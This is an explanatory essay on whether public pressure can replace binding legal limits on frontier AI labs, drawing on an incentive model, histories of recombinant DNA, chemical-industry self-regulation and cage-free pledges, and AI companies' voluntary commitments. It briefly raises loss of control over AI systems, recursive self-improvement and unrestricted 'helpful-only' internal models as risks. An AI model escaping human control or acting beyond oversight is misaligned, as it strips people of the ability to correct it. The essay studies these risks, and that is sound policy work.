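# Whether public pressure on AI labs can substitute for hard constraints on frontier research

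## What public pressure and binding limits are, and how each is meant to work

Frontier developers, or labs, are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The people who run the labs say openly that the technology could do serious harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), counts loss of control over AI systems among the risks, along with their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Among people who share that worry, some trust public pressure to keep a lab from taking a dangerous step, and others want binding limits.

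Public pressure is any reward or penalty, without legal force, that a developer receives from the public, the press, customers, staff, researchers or officials. Examples include a hostile newspaper story and a minister's request that has no statute behind it. A binding limit, or hard constraint, is a rule on what a lab may build or deploy that an outside authority can enforce against the lab's will. Some of these rules punish a lab after it takes a forbidden step. Others require prior approval, so no lab may take the step until an outside body permits it.

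Several familiar arrangements look like binding limits but work mainly through public pressure. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that carries no legal penalty of its own if the company breaks it, so only pressure holds the company to it, however firm the wording. The same is true of a safety framework, a company's own document saying which model capabilities trigger which safeguards or a halt. A law that requires labs to publish information is harder to classify. An authority can enforce it, but it doesn't restrict what labs build, and its main effect is to give outsiders information they can act on.

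Debates about public pressure and binding limits often conflate three claims. The first is that pressure can replace limits, making laws on building or deploying AI unnecessary. The second, more modest claim is that pressure can supplement limits by addressing problems the rules miss. The third is that pressure can lead to limits, because legislators act when enough people care. The first claim needs by far the most evidence, because pressure would have to work alone, including when a lab has the most to gain by going ahead. A lab fixing a product after complaints is decent evidence that pressure can supplement law, but weak evidence that it can replace it.

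Amodei relies on both public pressure and binding limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) credits "market-like forces" with spreading good practice through the industry, then sets out principles for legislation. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, Axios columnists VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote his reason for wanting a statute: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

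### How pressure reaches a lab

Public pressure can stop a dangerous step only if outsiders learn of it while the lab can still reverse it. They must then judge the step correctly, which is hard when even the developer may not know what a new model can do. Finally, they must penalize the lab, and the lab must change course in response.

Public pressure can fail at any of these steps, and the last is easy to overlook, since a company can respond to criticism by changing only its image. *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how campaigns that use corporate reputation as a lever can accidentally reward companies for looking better rather than being better. Critics can also weaken the incentive to improve by misjudging what a lab does. If they attack it about equally for safe and dangerous steps, the lab can't reduce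 the criticism by choosing the safe one.

Staff and recruits probably exert the strongest pressure, because few people can do the work and rival labs compete for them. Amodei writes that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls the wider effect a "Race to the Top". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the dynamic but suspects that some candidates name the practice to seem a good cultural fit, which would give rivals a false idea of how much it matters to recruits. Current employees also matter because they often know about a step before anyone outside does.

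*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a study of the labs' incentives, predicts that companies with a better reputation for safe development will attract the best staff and the most customers. It lists regulation as a separate incentive, though a lab could do the same safety work for either reason. Investors can withhold money from a company they think is reckless, but also from one they think is slow. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes the present market as a race for market share and investor cash, so customers and investors may well, on balance, push labs towards speed.

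The press and independent researchers impose few costs directly. They supply the facts and the judgement on which everyone else acts.

Officials can also pressure labs by threatening to pass a law. A lab may then restrain itself so that legislators lose interest, in which case pressure can work against binding limits. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) presents an economic model of boycotts, self-regulation and government regulation. When no regulator is active in the model, firms restrain themselves to prevent or end a boycott, and activists benefit. When a regulator is active, firms restrain themselves to avoid regulation, and being able to pressure firms directly leaves activists worse off and firms better off.

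Experimental evidence supports part of this. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested how voters, activists and government officials react when firms adopt voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. The result may not apply to AI, where several companies are asking for legislation. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that pressure brings about limits, since a campaign that wins a promise from the whole industry could make a law less likely.

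### A simple model of the lab's decision

A short formula shows what pressure has to achieve. Let G be what the lab gains from a step, in money or in position against its rivals. Let p be the chance that outsiders learn of the step in time, q the chance that they then judge it dangerous and respond, and C the cost they impose if they do. A lab that looks only to its own interest takes the step if

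G > p × q × C.

The figures below are illustrative and describe no actual company.

| Case | G | p | q | C | p × q × C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little disclosure | $2bn | 0.3 | 0.5 | $5bn | $0.75bn | Lab proceeds |
| Better disclosure | $2bn | 0.9 | 0.5 | $5bn | $2.25bn | Lab holds back |
| Better disclosure, and a rival advances | $3bn | 0.9 | 0.5 | $5bn | $2.25bn | Lab proceeds |

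In the opening case, the public could cost the lab $5bn, more than double what the step is worth, but the lab goes ahead because it will probably never have to pay. Without better disclosure, the cost would have to exceed about $13.3bn to deter the lab. Tripling the chance of discovery would also deter it, with no increase in public anger, which is why so many proposals concentrate on disclosure. Then a competitor moves, the step becomes worth $3bn, and the lab proceeds again, even though outsiders are as well informed and as willing to act as before.

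The formula does not include harm to other people. If the step carried an expected $20bn of damage to third parties, the lab's answer in each row would stay the same, except in so far as larger harm makes discovery or a response more likely, or the response more severe. Liability law, under which victims can sue, exists largely to close this gap by making whoever caused the harm pay for it, but it does so imperfectly. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984), the standard account in the economics of accidents, identifies two conditions that weaken liability: the party at fault may never face a suit, and it may be unable to pay for all the harm. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so further damage beyond that point adds nothing to its costs. In his September essay, Amodei worries about a swarm of AI agents that could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage,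 and the scale would only grow from there.

A company that reasons this way treats a fine as another expected cost, even though the rule is legally binding. If a regulator in the last row could also fine the lab $4bn, with a one-in-four chance of detecting and proving the breach, the expected cost would rise by $1bn to $3.25bn. The lab would then hold back until its next rival made the step worth more than that.

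Under prior approval, the lab's gain no longer settles whether it takes a step, because it needs consent from another body, which can count the harm to third parties that the lab left out. A step that nobody outside the lab understands would go ahead under a system of penalties, but under prior approval it waits until the lab has produced enough evidence to satisfy the approver. The formula applies again if a lab considers taking the step in secret, so an approval system still needs a way to find unapproved work. It also needs a competent approver who is hard to pressure, since a careless one would give a dangerous model official approval.

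Real labs do not decide by calculation alone. Amodei writes that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, and Mowshowitz reads the record as showing that the company sometimes does so and sometimes does not. Scruples lower G in the formula and help most when the calculation is already close, but the least scrupulous lab may have none.

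### Why research and internal use are harder to watch

The value of p depends heavily on where the dangerous step takes place. When a lab releases a product, outsiders can examine it whether or not the company cooperates. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists user reports, analysis by researchers, media coverage and scrutiny by competitors as signals that a release generates. It also observes that companies often make real improvements once problems become visible.

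Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release, produces none of these signals. Outsiders learn about it when the company or an employee chooses to disclose it. They often have no obvious time to examine an internal system, because it may have no launch date or version numbers as a product does, and the lab can continually retrain it and connect it to other systems. Kwon and Casper describe this as circular, because overseers need information that only oversight could compel.

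AI systems used inside a lab are less visible than released products, but not necessarily less risky. According to Kwon and Casper, labs often use "helpful-only" versions of their models internally, which comply with any request, whereas the versions they sell refuse harmful ones. An internal system may also be able to alter experimental code or launch training runs, powers that outside customers don't get. Labs want internal systems to have these powers because they speed up research. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Decisions about internal use therefore shape future products at a stage the public cannot see.

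*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the evaluation group Apollo Research, predicted that AI companies would first use their most advanced systems internally and might never release some of them. It also predicted that labs would cut back external releases to protect a competitive lead. If that happens, labs' work becomes less visible, which lowers p, and customers cannot boycott a model that nobody sells, which lowers C.

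Other dangerous industries deal with this by giving the government inside access before anything reaches the market. Kwon and Casper point to American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data, and to drug companies, which must give the regulator their trial protocols and results before and during testing. Amodei's September essay proposes a private counterpart, an "embedded evaluator" from outside the lab with access similar to an employee's. A more radical idea is to publish almost all frontier research. Either would raise p. But unless a law requires the evaluator's access, the company can withdraw it, and would be most tempted to do so when the evaluator would be most useful.

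### The case for relying on pressure

Public pressure can act faster than legislation. A newspaper can publish tomorrow and a recruit can turn down an offer today, while a statute needs a majority to pass it and then an agency to apply it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's slow-moving tree, who takes a whole day to say hello. He notes that over four years, AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In early December 2026, eleven weeks after Amodei's call to slow the frontier, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws. Eleven weeks is a short time for a legislature, but AI can advance considerably in that time at the pace Amodei describes.

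Rules written early also go out of date. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), which advocates regulation, suggested using training computation to identify the models that need oversight. It granted in the same passage that better data or new algorithms could produce equally strong models by other means, and that its definition was not yet precise enough for a regulator to use. Critics, by contrast, can turn to a new danger without amending a rule. Shavell's analysis offers some support, since one factor he weighs is whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk, and the lab usually knows more about a new AI model.

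Mild pressure may also be enough. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charitable funder Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, argued in an interview with Robert Wiblin that AI development is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would like to slow down but feels forced to race. He thinks safety-minded labs can help by working out precautions that are easy for others to adopt. In terms of the formula, a lab gains very little by skipping such a precaution, so even weak pressure can secure it. *Corporate campaigns work*, another essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that campaigns against companies have an unusually strong record in animal advocacy and treats this as encouraging, while acknowledging that AI is a different field. Pressure seems most credible when the precaution is easy to adopt. Getting a lab to forgo the next big gain in capability is much harder.

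Some defenders of the voluntary approach worry mainly about what regulation would cost. At the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed a self-regulation document from the White House and leading AI companies as in many ways a positive step, while noting that other questions remained open, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. VandeHei and Allen report that David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, attacked Amodei's legislative plan as "regulatory capture". His point is that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and makers of small custom models cannot. This is a serious objection to a badly drawn law, but limiting the law to the few largest developers would address much of it, and the objection does not show that public pressure would achieve what a law would.

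### The case for binding limits

Advocates of binding limits most often cite competition as the reason for them. Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* argues that without enforceable standards for everyone, some companies will cut corners for profit and leave society to bear the consequences. Karpf, who doubts that the industry should police itself at all, adds that regulation changes what the market rewards. In the formula, part of a lab's gain (G) from a risky step comes from not falling behind, and a rule that also holds back its rivals removes that part. In the third row of the table, such a rule would lower G from $3bn back to $2bn, and the existing pressure would deter the lab again. Pressure on one company at a time cannot do this. It can even make matters worse, because it falls hardest on companies with a reputation to protect and lets those without one pull ahead.

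Mowshowitz also objects that the Race to the Top requires Anthropic to stay near the front to pull other labs along, which speeds up the race in capabilities. He thinks Anthropic's safety standard, the "top" in this race, is woefully inadequate. If he is right, pressure could lead every lab to match the best one and still leave the danger in place.

Public pressure is poorly suited to harm that nobody can undo, because it leads a company to repair a product after people have been hurt and complained. That is tolerable when the early mistakes are small, but Anderljung and colleagues give three reasons to expect otherwise from frontier models. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in wide use, and models can spread quickly beyond anyone's control. A lab that has lost control of copies of its model cannot respond to criticism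 by withdrawing it. The group, which included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, called self-regulation an important first step but judged it unlikely to be enough. They explored options including licences for deploying frontier models, perhaps for developing them as well, and a supervisory authority with power to punish violations, but they also warned against overregulation.

By late 2026 some people in the industry held this view too. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI business, told Axios that "there is no path forward without regulation". Tom Wheeler made the public policy case in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*. Proposals differ on what form the law should take. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, want a statute but seek an alternative to both pure self-regulation and strict approval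 before release. An article in Lawfare proposes borrowing from American finance, where industry bodies such as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority govern their own members under federal supervision.

Economists who compare liability with safety regulation have mostly recommended using both. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, the regulator sets imperfect rules because it lacks information, and the threat of lawsuits is too weak because some injurers escape suit or cannot pay. Neither tool is better in general, but using both usually works better than using either alone. Amodei likewise wants AI regulation in addition to liability, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability "cannot do the job on its own". The model covers courts and regulators and does not directly address pressure from newspapers or recruits. But its argument for combining tools plausibly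 extends to public pressure, because a loss of reputation, like a lawsuit, may never come and may be too small when it does.

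## Earlier cases in genetics, chemicals and egg farming

Public pressure has a longer record in other industries than in AI. In 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments. After a gas leak killed thousands of people in the Indian city of Bhopal in 1984, American chemical manufacturers adopted a code of conduct. More recently, animal advocates persuaded food companies to give up eggs from caged hens. The law played some part in all of these cases, so it is hard to tell how much the pressure achieved by itself.

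### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* how the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object. The hybrid might end up in E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and nobody knew what it would do there. Berg consulted other scientists and then postponed that part of the experiment, although no law required him to.

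Three years later, in a letter to the journal *Science* titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and eight colleagues (1974) asked the whole field to defer two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria or to the DNA of other viruses. The signatories admitted that they were judging potential risks with very little data. They also asked the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines.

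Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, write that scientists universally observed the pause, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* gives the same account. Berg and Maxine Singer both helped organize the effort, and the letter provided for no inspections, so "universally" probably means that nobody came across a breach. Still, some scientists did give up work they were already doing. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, sent hundreds of colleagues a memorandum pledging to stop his own experiments of the first kind.

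Scientists gave up little by complying with the pause, which lasted about seven months and covered only two kinds of experiment. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) noted in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that the techniques had no practical application yet, so no company was waiting to sell the results. Cheating would also have brought little reward. Scientists get credit for a discovery by publishing the evidence, as Fredrickson points out, so a biologist who broke the pause would have had to reveal the violation to get credit.

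About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to end the pause. Berg chose the guests, and only a handful came from companies. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers described how courts and regulators might treat an accident. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to agree on something themselves. The next morning they voted for a statement that let most of the work resume, under safeguards that grew stricter with the estimated risk. The lowest level required little more than lab coats and no eating at the bench, while the highest required air locks, showers at the exit and weakened microbes that could not grow outside the laboratory. The scientists agreed to keep deferring a few experiments, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous microbes. Four or five people voted against the statement, including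 James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter.

In the United States, the purely voluntary period ended the day after the Asilomar conference closed, when a new NIH advisory committee adopted the conference's statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. Even so, Fredrickson, who became NIH director in 1975, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that by the spring of 1976 the voluntary agreements were "losing their hold on the scientists". That June he issued the NIH's full guidelines, which were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to the federal notice *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*.

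NIH called its rules guidelines, but they worked much like binding limits for anyone who depended on NIH money. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Regulation of Genetic Engineering*, a 1981 study for the US Congress, explains that NIH could cut off funds for an offending project or for all such projects at the institution. At first, scientists also needed prior approval, through review by a local committee and an NIH office, for any permitted experiment. In one review the study describes, the applicant had failed to mention that the species supplying the DNA could make a potent neurotoxin. A member of the NIH committee happened to know the species, and the committee turned the application down.

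By 1981 officials knew of three violations, none of which had threatened health or the environment. The Office of Technology Assessment declined to call this a success, because other violations could equally have gone unnoticed. A science writer who spent three months in a university laboratory in 1976 thought it was "almost chic not to know the NIH rules" among the younger researchers. If some scientists ignored rules that could cost them their grants, the claim that everyone observed the earlier pause is somewhat doubtful.

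### How far the genetics rules reached private firms

The NIH guidelines did not bind companies, which did not need NIH grants. A committee of federal agencies concluded in 1977 that only a new statute could cover all recombinant DNA research, and members of Congress introduced 12 bills in 1977 and 1978. Scientists lobbied hard against them, and none became law. Berg and Singer list avoiding restrictive national legislation as one benefit of the scientists' early caution. Their account fits a concern among economists who study corporate self-regulation that voluntary restraint can head off a law.

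Some cities and states did pass controls. Cambridge, Massachusetts, added its own restrictions in 1977, Berkeley, California, required private researchers to follow the NIH guidelines, and Maryland and New York passed state laws. The Office of Technology Assessment lists these measures, although the National Library of Medicine's history states that no federal, state or local controls became law.

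Elsewhere, companies could choose whether to follow the NIH guidelines. In May 1979 the NIH advisory committee voted nine to six, with six abstentions, to make them mandatory for institutions without NIH funding, but Joseph Califano, the health secretary, kept to a voluntary scheme. A company could submit its plans for review, but it could first ask officials whether they would have to release the papers to the public, and withdraw them if so. NIH could not penalise a company that broke the rules. Patricia King, a lawyer on the committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds", because the committee would seem to approve projects over which it had no authority.

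Her fears did not visibly come true. The Office of Technology Assessment found no evidence that companies were breaking the guidelines, and it gave reasons why they might follow them. If someone sued after an accident, a court would probably use the guidelines to judge whether the company had been careless. Companies also wanted to avoid a statute. Drug makers already took similar precautions against contamination of their products, so the guidelines added little expense. The office worried more about firms that would enter later, which would not remember when legislation had seemed inevitable and would be trying to catch up with competitors. Compliance may therefore have depended on a threat of legislation that was already fading.

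While NIH's rules prohibited cloning the hepatitis B virus in the United States, two European groups gained a head start of about a year. The feared hazards never appeared, and NIH gradually relaxed its restrictions. By 1981 scientists could do about 85 percent of permitted experiments at the lowest level of containment. Berg and Singer recommend that other regulators also start with strict rules and loosen them as knowledge grows. The lesson is limited, though, because nobody can tell whether the pause prevented an accident, and it never had to hold against researchers who stood to make a fortune by breaking it.

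As in genetics in 1974, people close to frontier AI research raised the alarm before any disaster, and they disagreed about a danger they could not yet measure. But AI labs do not depend on a public agency that can threaten to withdraw its funding. A lab that gives up a training run may lose customers and investors. Labs can also profit from a secret advance by using it internally, whereas a biologist had to publish. Today's labs are more like the private biotechnology firms of about 1980 than the scientists at Asilomar, and the evidence that those firms behaved well comes from very little monitoring.

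### Responsible Care

The chemical industry had a worse reputation to repair. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal did much of the damage. Most people who didn't live near a plant could not tell one chemical company from another, so careful manufacturers suffered for other companies' mistakes. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output, responded with a programme called Responsible Care.

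Every member of the association had to join the programme. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, on matters such as accident prevention and waste, but they set no pollution targets, so each company chose its own. A firm could meet the requirement to reduce waste by redesigning a production process or, as King and Lenox observe, by using less paper in its offices. Companies graded their own progress once a year and sent the association the result, signed by the chief executive. No outsider had to check it. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for failing to comply.

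Scholars disagreed about whether such a programme could work. Some expected meetings between companies to take the place of penalties, because executives would be embarrassed to lag behind their peers and would learn cheaper ways to cut pollution. Others expected dirty companies to join for the sake of their reputation and then do little. King and Lenox call this risk a "smoke screen", since shared membership makes careful and careless firms look alike. Membership can also protect a company after an accident, because the company can cite it as proof that it took safety seriously.

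King and Lenox compared chemical companies in the Responsible Care programme with those outside it from 1987 to 1996. They found no sign that the programme had sped up its members' environmental improvement. If anything, members improved more slowly than non-members. They concluded that an industry will struggle to regulate itself effectively without explicit sanctions.

A simple comparison like this can mislead because companies choose whether to join the association. Large firms with difficult pollution problems might be more likely to join, and might have improved slowly anyway. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) tried to allow for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* They studied 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001, weighting each chemical by its toxicity. They estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution by about 16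 percent on average, compared with similar plants whose owners had not joined. The estimate depends on how well the statistical correction works, but it points in the same direction as the earlier result.

Public anger may still have affected chemical companies. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Michael Lenox said that the industry as a whole had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. Non-members faced that pressure too. The studies cast doubt on whether the industry's chosen response made any further difference.

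The industry's defenders replied that researchers were judging an old version of the programme. They told the newspaper that by 2002 the association had replaced its codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme that third parties verified. Later research gives them some support. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King writes that changes to Responsible Care seem to have helped, as participants had become more likely to have environmental management systems that were reducing the toxic chemicals they generated. This is weak evidence for outside certification in particular, because the association changed several things at around the same time.

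King reports that Responsible Care raised the chemical industry's share prices by making the public less worried about chemical production. Barnett and King also found that it reduced how much one participant's troubles spilled over to the rest of the industry. This is a drawback for anyone relying on public pressure, because a company that suffers less from other companies' accidents has less reason to make them behave responsibly.

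A lab's safety framework has some of the same weaknesses as the early Responsible Care codes. The company chooses the thresholds and usually judges whether it has met them. The labs may have one advantage because there are so few of them. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists free riding among the main obstacles to self-regulation, and a small group can watch its members more easily than an association of 180 can. A single large firm may also gain enough from the industry's good reputation to pay for most of the effort itself.

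American nuclear power suggests that a small industry can help police itself when a regulator backs it. King and Lenox note that the operators' own safety institute twice passed its assessments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In one case the commission ordered a shutdown, which the institute had no authority to do.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

Congress also responded to Bhopal, passing a law in 1986 that created the Toxics Release Inventory. Industrial plants above a certain size must report every year how much of each listed chemical they release, and the government publishes the figures. The law doesn't limit how much they release, so it leaves punishing heavy polluters to outsiders.

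Investors reacted straight away. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that the companies that had reported lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day in 1989 when the first figures came out. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell the most after the figures appeared went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industry. This is some of the better evidence that pressure can change what companies do, since the law only required them to report the numbers.

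The reported cuts may be larger than the real ones, however. Companies supply the figures themselves and can often estimate a release instead of measuring it. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that, for some chemicals, the large drops companies reported did not appear in the readings. Congress also tightened the rules on air pollution in 1990, so not every real reduction can be credited to the inventory.

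Even with these flaws, the inventory gave outsiders plant-level data that Responsible Care did not. A journalist could look up a named plant and compare its releases of a particular chemical, in pounds, with those of a nearby plant. Researchers could also use the data to test whether members of Responsible Care were really cleaner, which made it much harder for companies to use membership as cover for a poor record. In terms of the lab's decision described earlier, the law raised the chance that outsiders would find out and left them to impose the penalty.

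An equivalent law for AI would face a measurement problem. Dangerous capability has no unit as good as pounds of benzene, and labs largely choose the tests behind their system cards, the reports they publish on a model's tests and risks. Yearly disclosure also suits repeated harms, such as a steady stream of security failures, better than a single irreversible step. A chemical plant pollutes year after year, so a company that investors punish in June can still pollute less by December.

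### Cage-free eggs

Animal advocates had more success with promises than the chemical industry did, largely because they asked for something simple. From about 2015 to 2018, they got almost all the largest American and European retailers, fast-food chains and catering companies to pledge to stop using eggs from caged hens. Some groups negotiated politely with companies, while others organized petitions and protests and damaged the reputations of companies that refused.

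Most companies whose deadlines arrived seem to have kept their cage-free pledges. Lewis Bollard, who ran the farm animal programme at Open Philanthropy, counted almost 1,000 that had done so by about 2023, or 88 percent of those that had promised to go cage-free by the end of the previous year. Open Philanthropy paid for many of these campaigns, so Bollard is not a neutral judge. His figure also counts companies rather than hens, so a small restaurant chain counts as much as a large supermarket, and it excludes companies whose deadlines had not yet arrived.

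State laws account for some of this success. In 2018, California voters approved a ban on selling eggs from caged hens, wherever the hens lived, and Massachusetts and several other states have passed similar laws. A supermarket chain that sells only cage-free eggs in California is obeying the law, even if it made a pledge years before. The fulfilment rate doesn't show how many companies would have switched without the bans, or how far the pledges made the bans possible by giving farmers a reason to build cage-free barns and leaving fewer companies with a motive to oppose the law. The best sign that pressure had an effect of its own is that campaigners also won pledges in countries such as Brazil and Thailand, where American state laws don't apply.

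The demand was also modest, since a food company could switch within weeks or months and pay perhaps 10 or 20 percent more for a single ingredient. A former campaigner at The Humane League, one of the groups behind the pledges, came to see each company's choice as a fairly simple comparison between the financial cost of holding out and the cost of giving in. Even a fairly small campaign could cost a company more than switching would. It also helped that anyone can tell whether a hen is in a cage, and that changing eggs does not put a company at a lasting disadvantage to its competitors.

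The same campaigner doubted that the method would work on AI labs, because there may be no clear limit to what a lab could lose by falling behind. When Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing, Google treated it as an emergency, although it held more than 90 percent of the search market. But even a short disruption hurts a lab in a close race, and the campaigner later acknowledged that this gives protesters more power. Either way, a campaign is more likely to win a small concession, such as publishing certain test results before a release, than to stop a lab's next model.

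The wording of a pledge also matters. According to the campaigner, food companies gladly promised to care about animal welfare but were much more reluctant to promise to meet a particular certified standard, because critics could hold them to it. When advocates wanted farmers to use slower-growing chickens but did not yet know which breeds were best, they got companies to commit to whatever breeds a named certifier would approve once its research was complete. AI campaigners could similarly ask labs to agree now to run safety tests that an outside body will design later. The campaigners would first need a certifier that both the labs and their critics trust.

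## Safety promises AI companies made, and how they kept or changed them

AI companies have made promises, such as careful testing and good security, that are much harder to check than a food company's switch to cage-free eggs. They made some of these promises jointly to governments and wrote others into their own safety frameworks. At first, no AI statute required them to keep these promises, so their record is a fairly direct test of which promises public pressure can make a lab keep.

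### Promises to governments

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to "red-team" their models by having testers attack them in search of dangerous behaviour and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. The other four commitments covered labels for AI-generated images and sound, public reports on what models can and can't do, research into social risks, and work on problems such as climate change. The companies intended the commitments to apply until regulation covered the same issues, but nobody was responsible for checking that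 they kept them.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a model's risks were intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below them. This was a written promise to stop, but each company judged for itself whether its risks were below the thresholds, and no authority could overrule it.

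Many companies met the Paris deadline for publishing safety frameworks. Peter Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* lists new or updated frameworks from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42. Publishing a document by a certain date takes little effort and is easy to verify. A company that has published a framework may still be unwilling to stop when one of its models reaches a threshold.

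### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that the 16 companies had kept their word by the end of 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording. For model weights, for instance, they checked whether a company had cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on staff access. A company earned a point only if it had published enough evidence itself, so leaks, news reports and outside analysis didn't count. Two researchers scored every company separately, agreed about 76 percent of the time, and settled the remaining cases with their co-authors.

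The companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 percent, and Apple scored lowest at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association of frontier developers that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other companies.

Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated images and sound, at 92 percent, but half of the 16 made no models that produce either and mostly got their marks by default. The eight that did averaged 84 percent, still higher than the score for any other commitment. On public reporting, all 16 described what their models could do, which the market rewards anyway. OpenAI, the top scorer overall, got no credit for reporting its models' limitations.

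Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent and 11 companies at zero. The paper also gives an average of 22.9 percent, but the company scores it describes average about 17. Rewards for reporting flaws also scored low, at 34 percent.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. The companies had agreed to publish information only under the public reporting commitment, and a company with excellent security may have good reasons not to describe it. Silence about rewards is stronger evidence of a broken promise, because a reward that nobody has heard of attracts no reports. The scoring was also generous in places. Meta earned a point for protecting children through partnerships with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

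Nobody knows what the companies would have done without the commitments, which is the main gap in the evidence on what pressure achieves. Companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69 percent on average, compared with 45 percent for those that signed in September, although both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' ordinary business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, a high score partly reflects what a company was already doing before it signed.

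The group recommends that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has met them, and that companies publish a progress report, perhaps six months after signing. The advice is still useful because the White House and leading labs agreed on another voluntary document in 2026.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the most capable models in the world, but published its safety results only weeks later. Until then, outsiders had no results from which to judge whether the model had dangerous capabilities, even though Google itself was warning that Gemini models might reach a critical level of cyberattack capability within months. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* contrasted both releases with the companies' promise to the White House to "publish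 reports for all new significant model public releases".

Google told the news site TechCrunch that it had tested the model, that it considered the release experimental, and that more documentation would come. OpenAI told the same site that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get a separate system card. Google's explanation is weaker on safety grounds, because members of the public were already using the model, regardless of what Google called the release.

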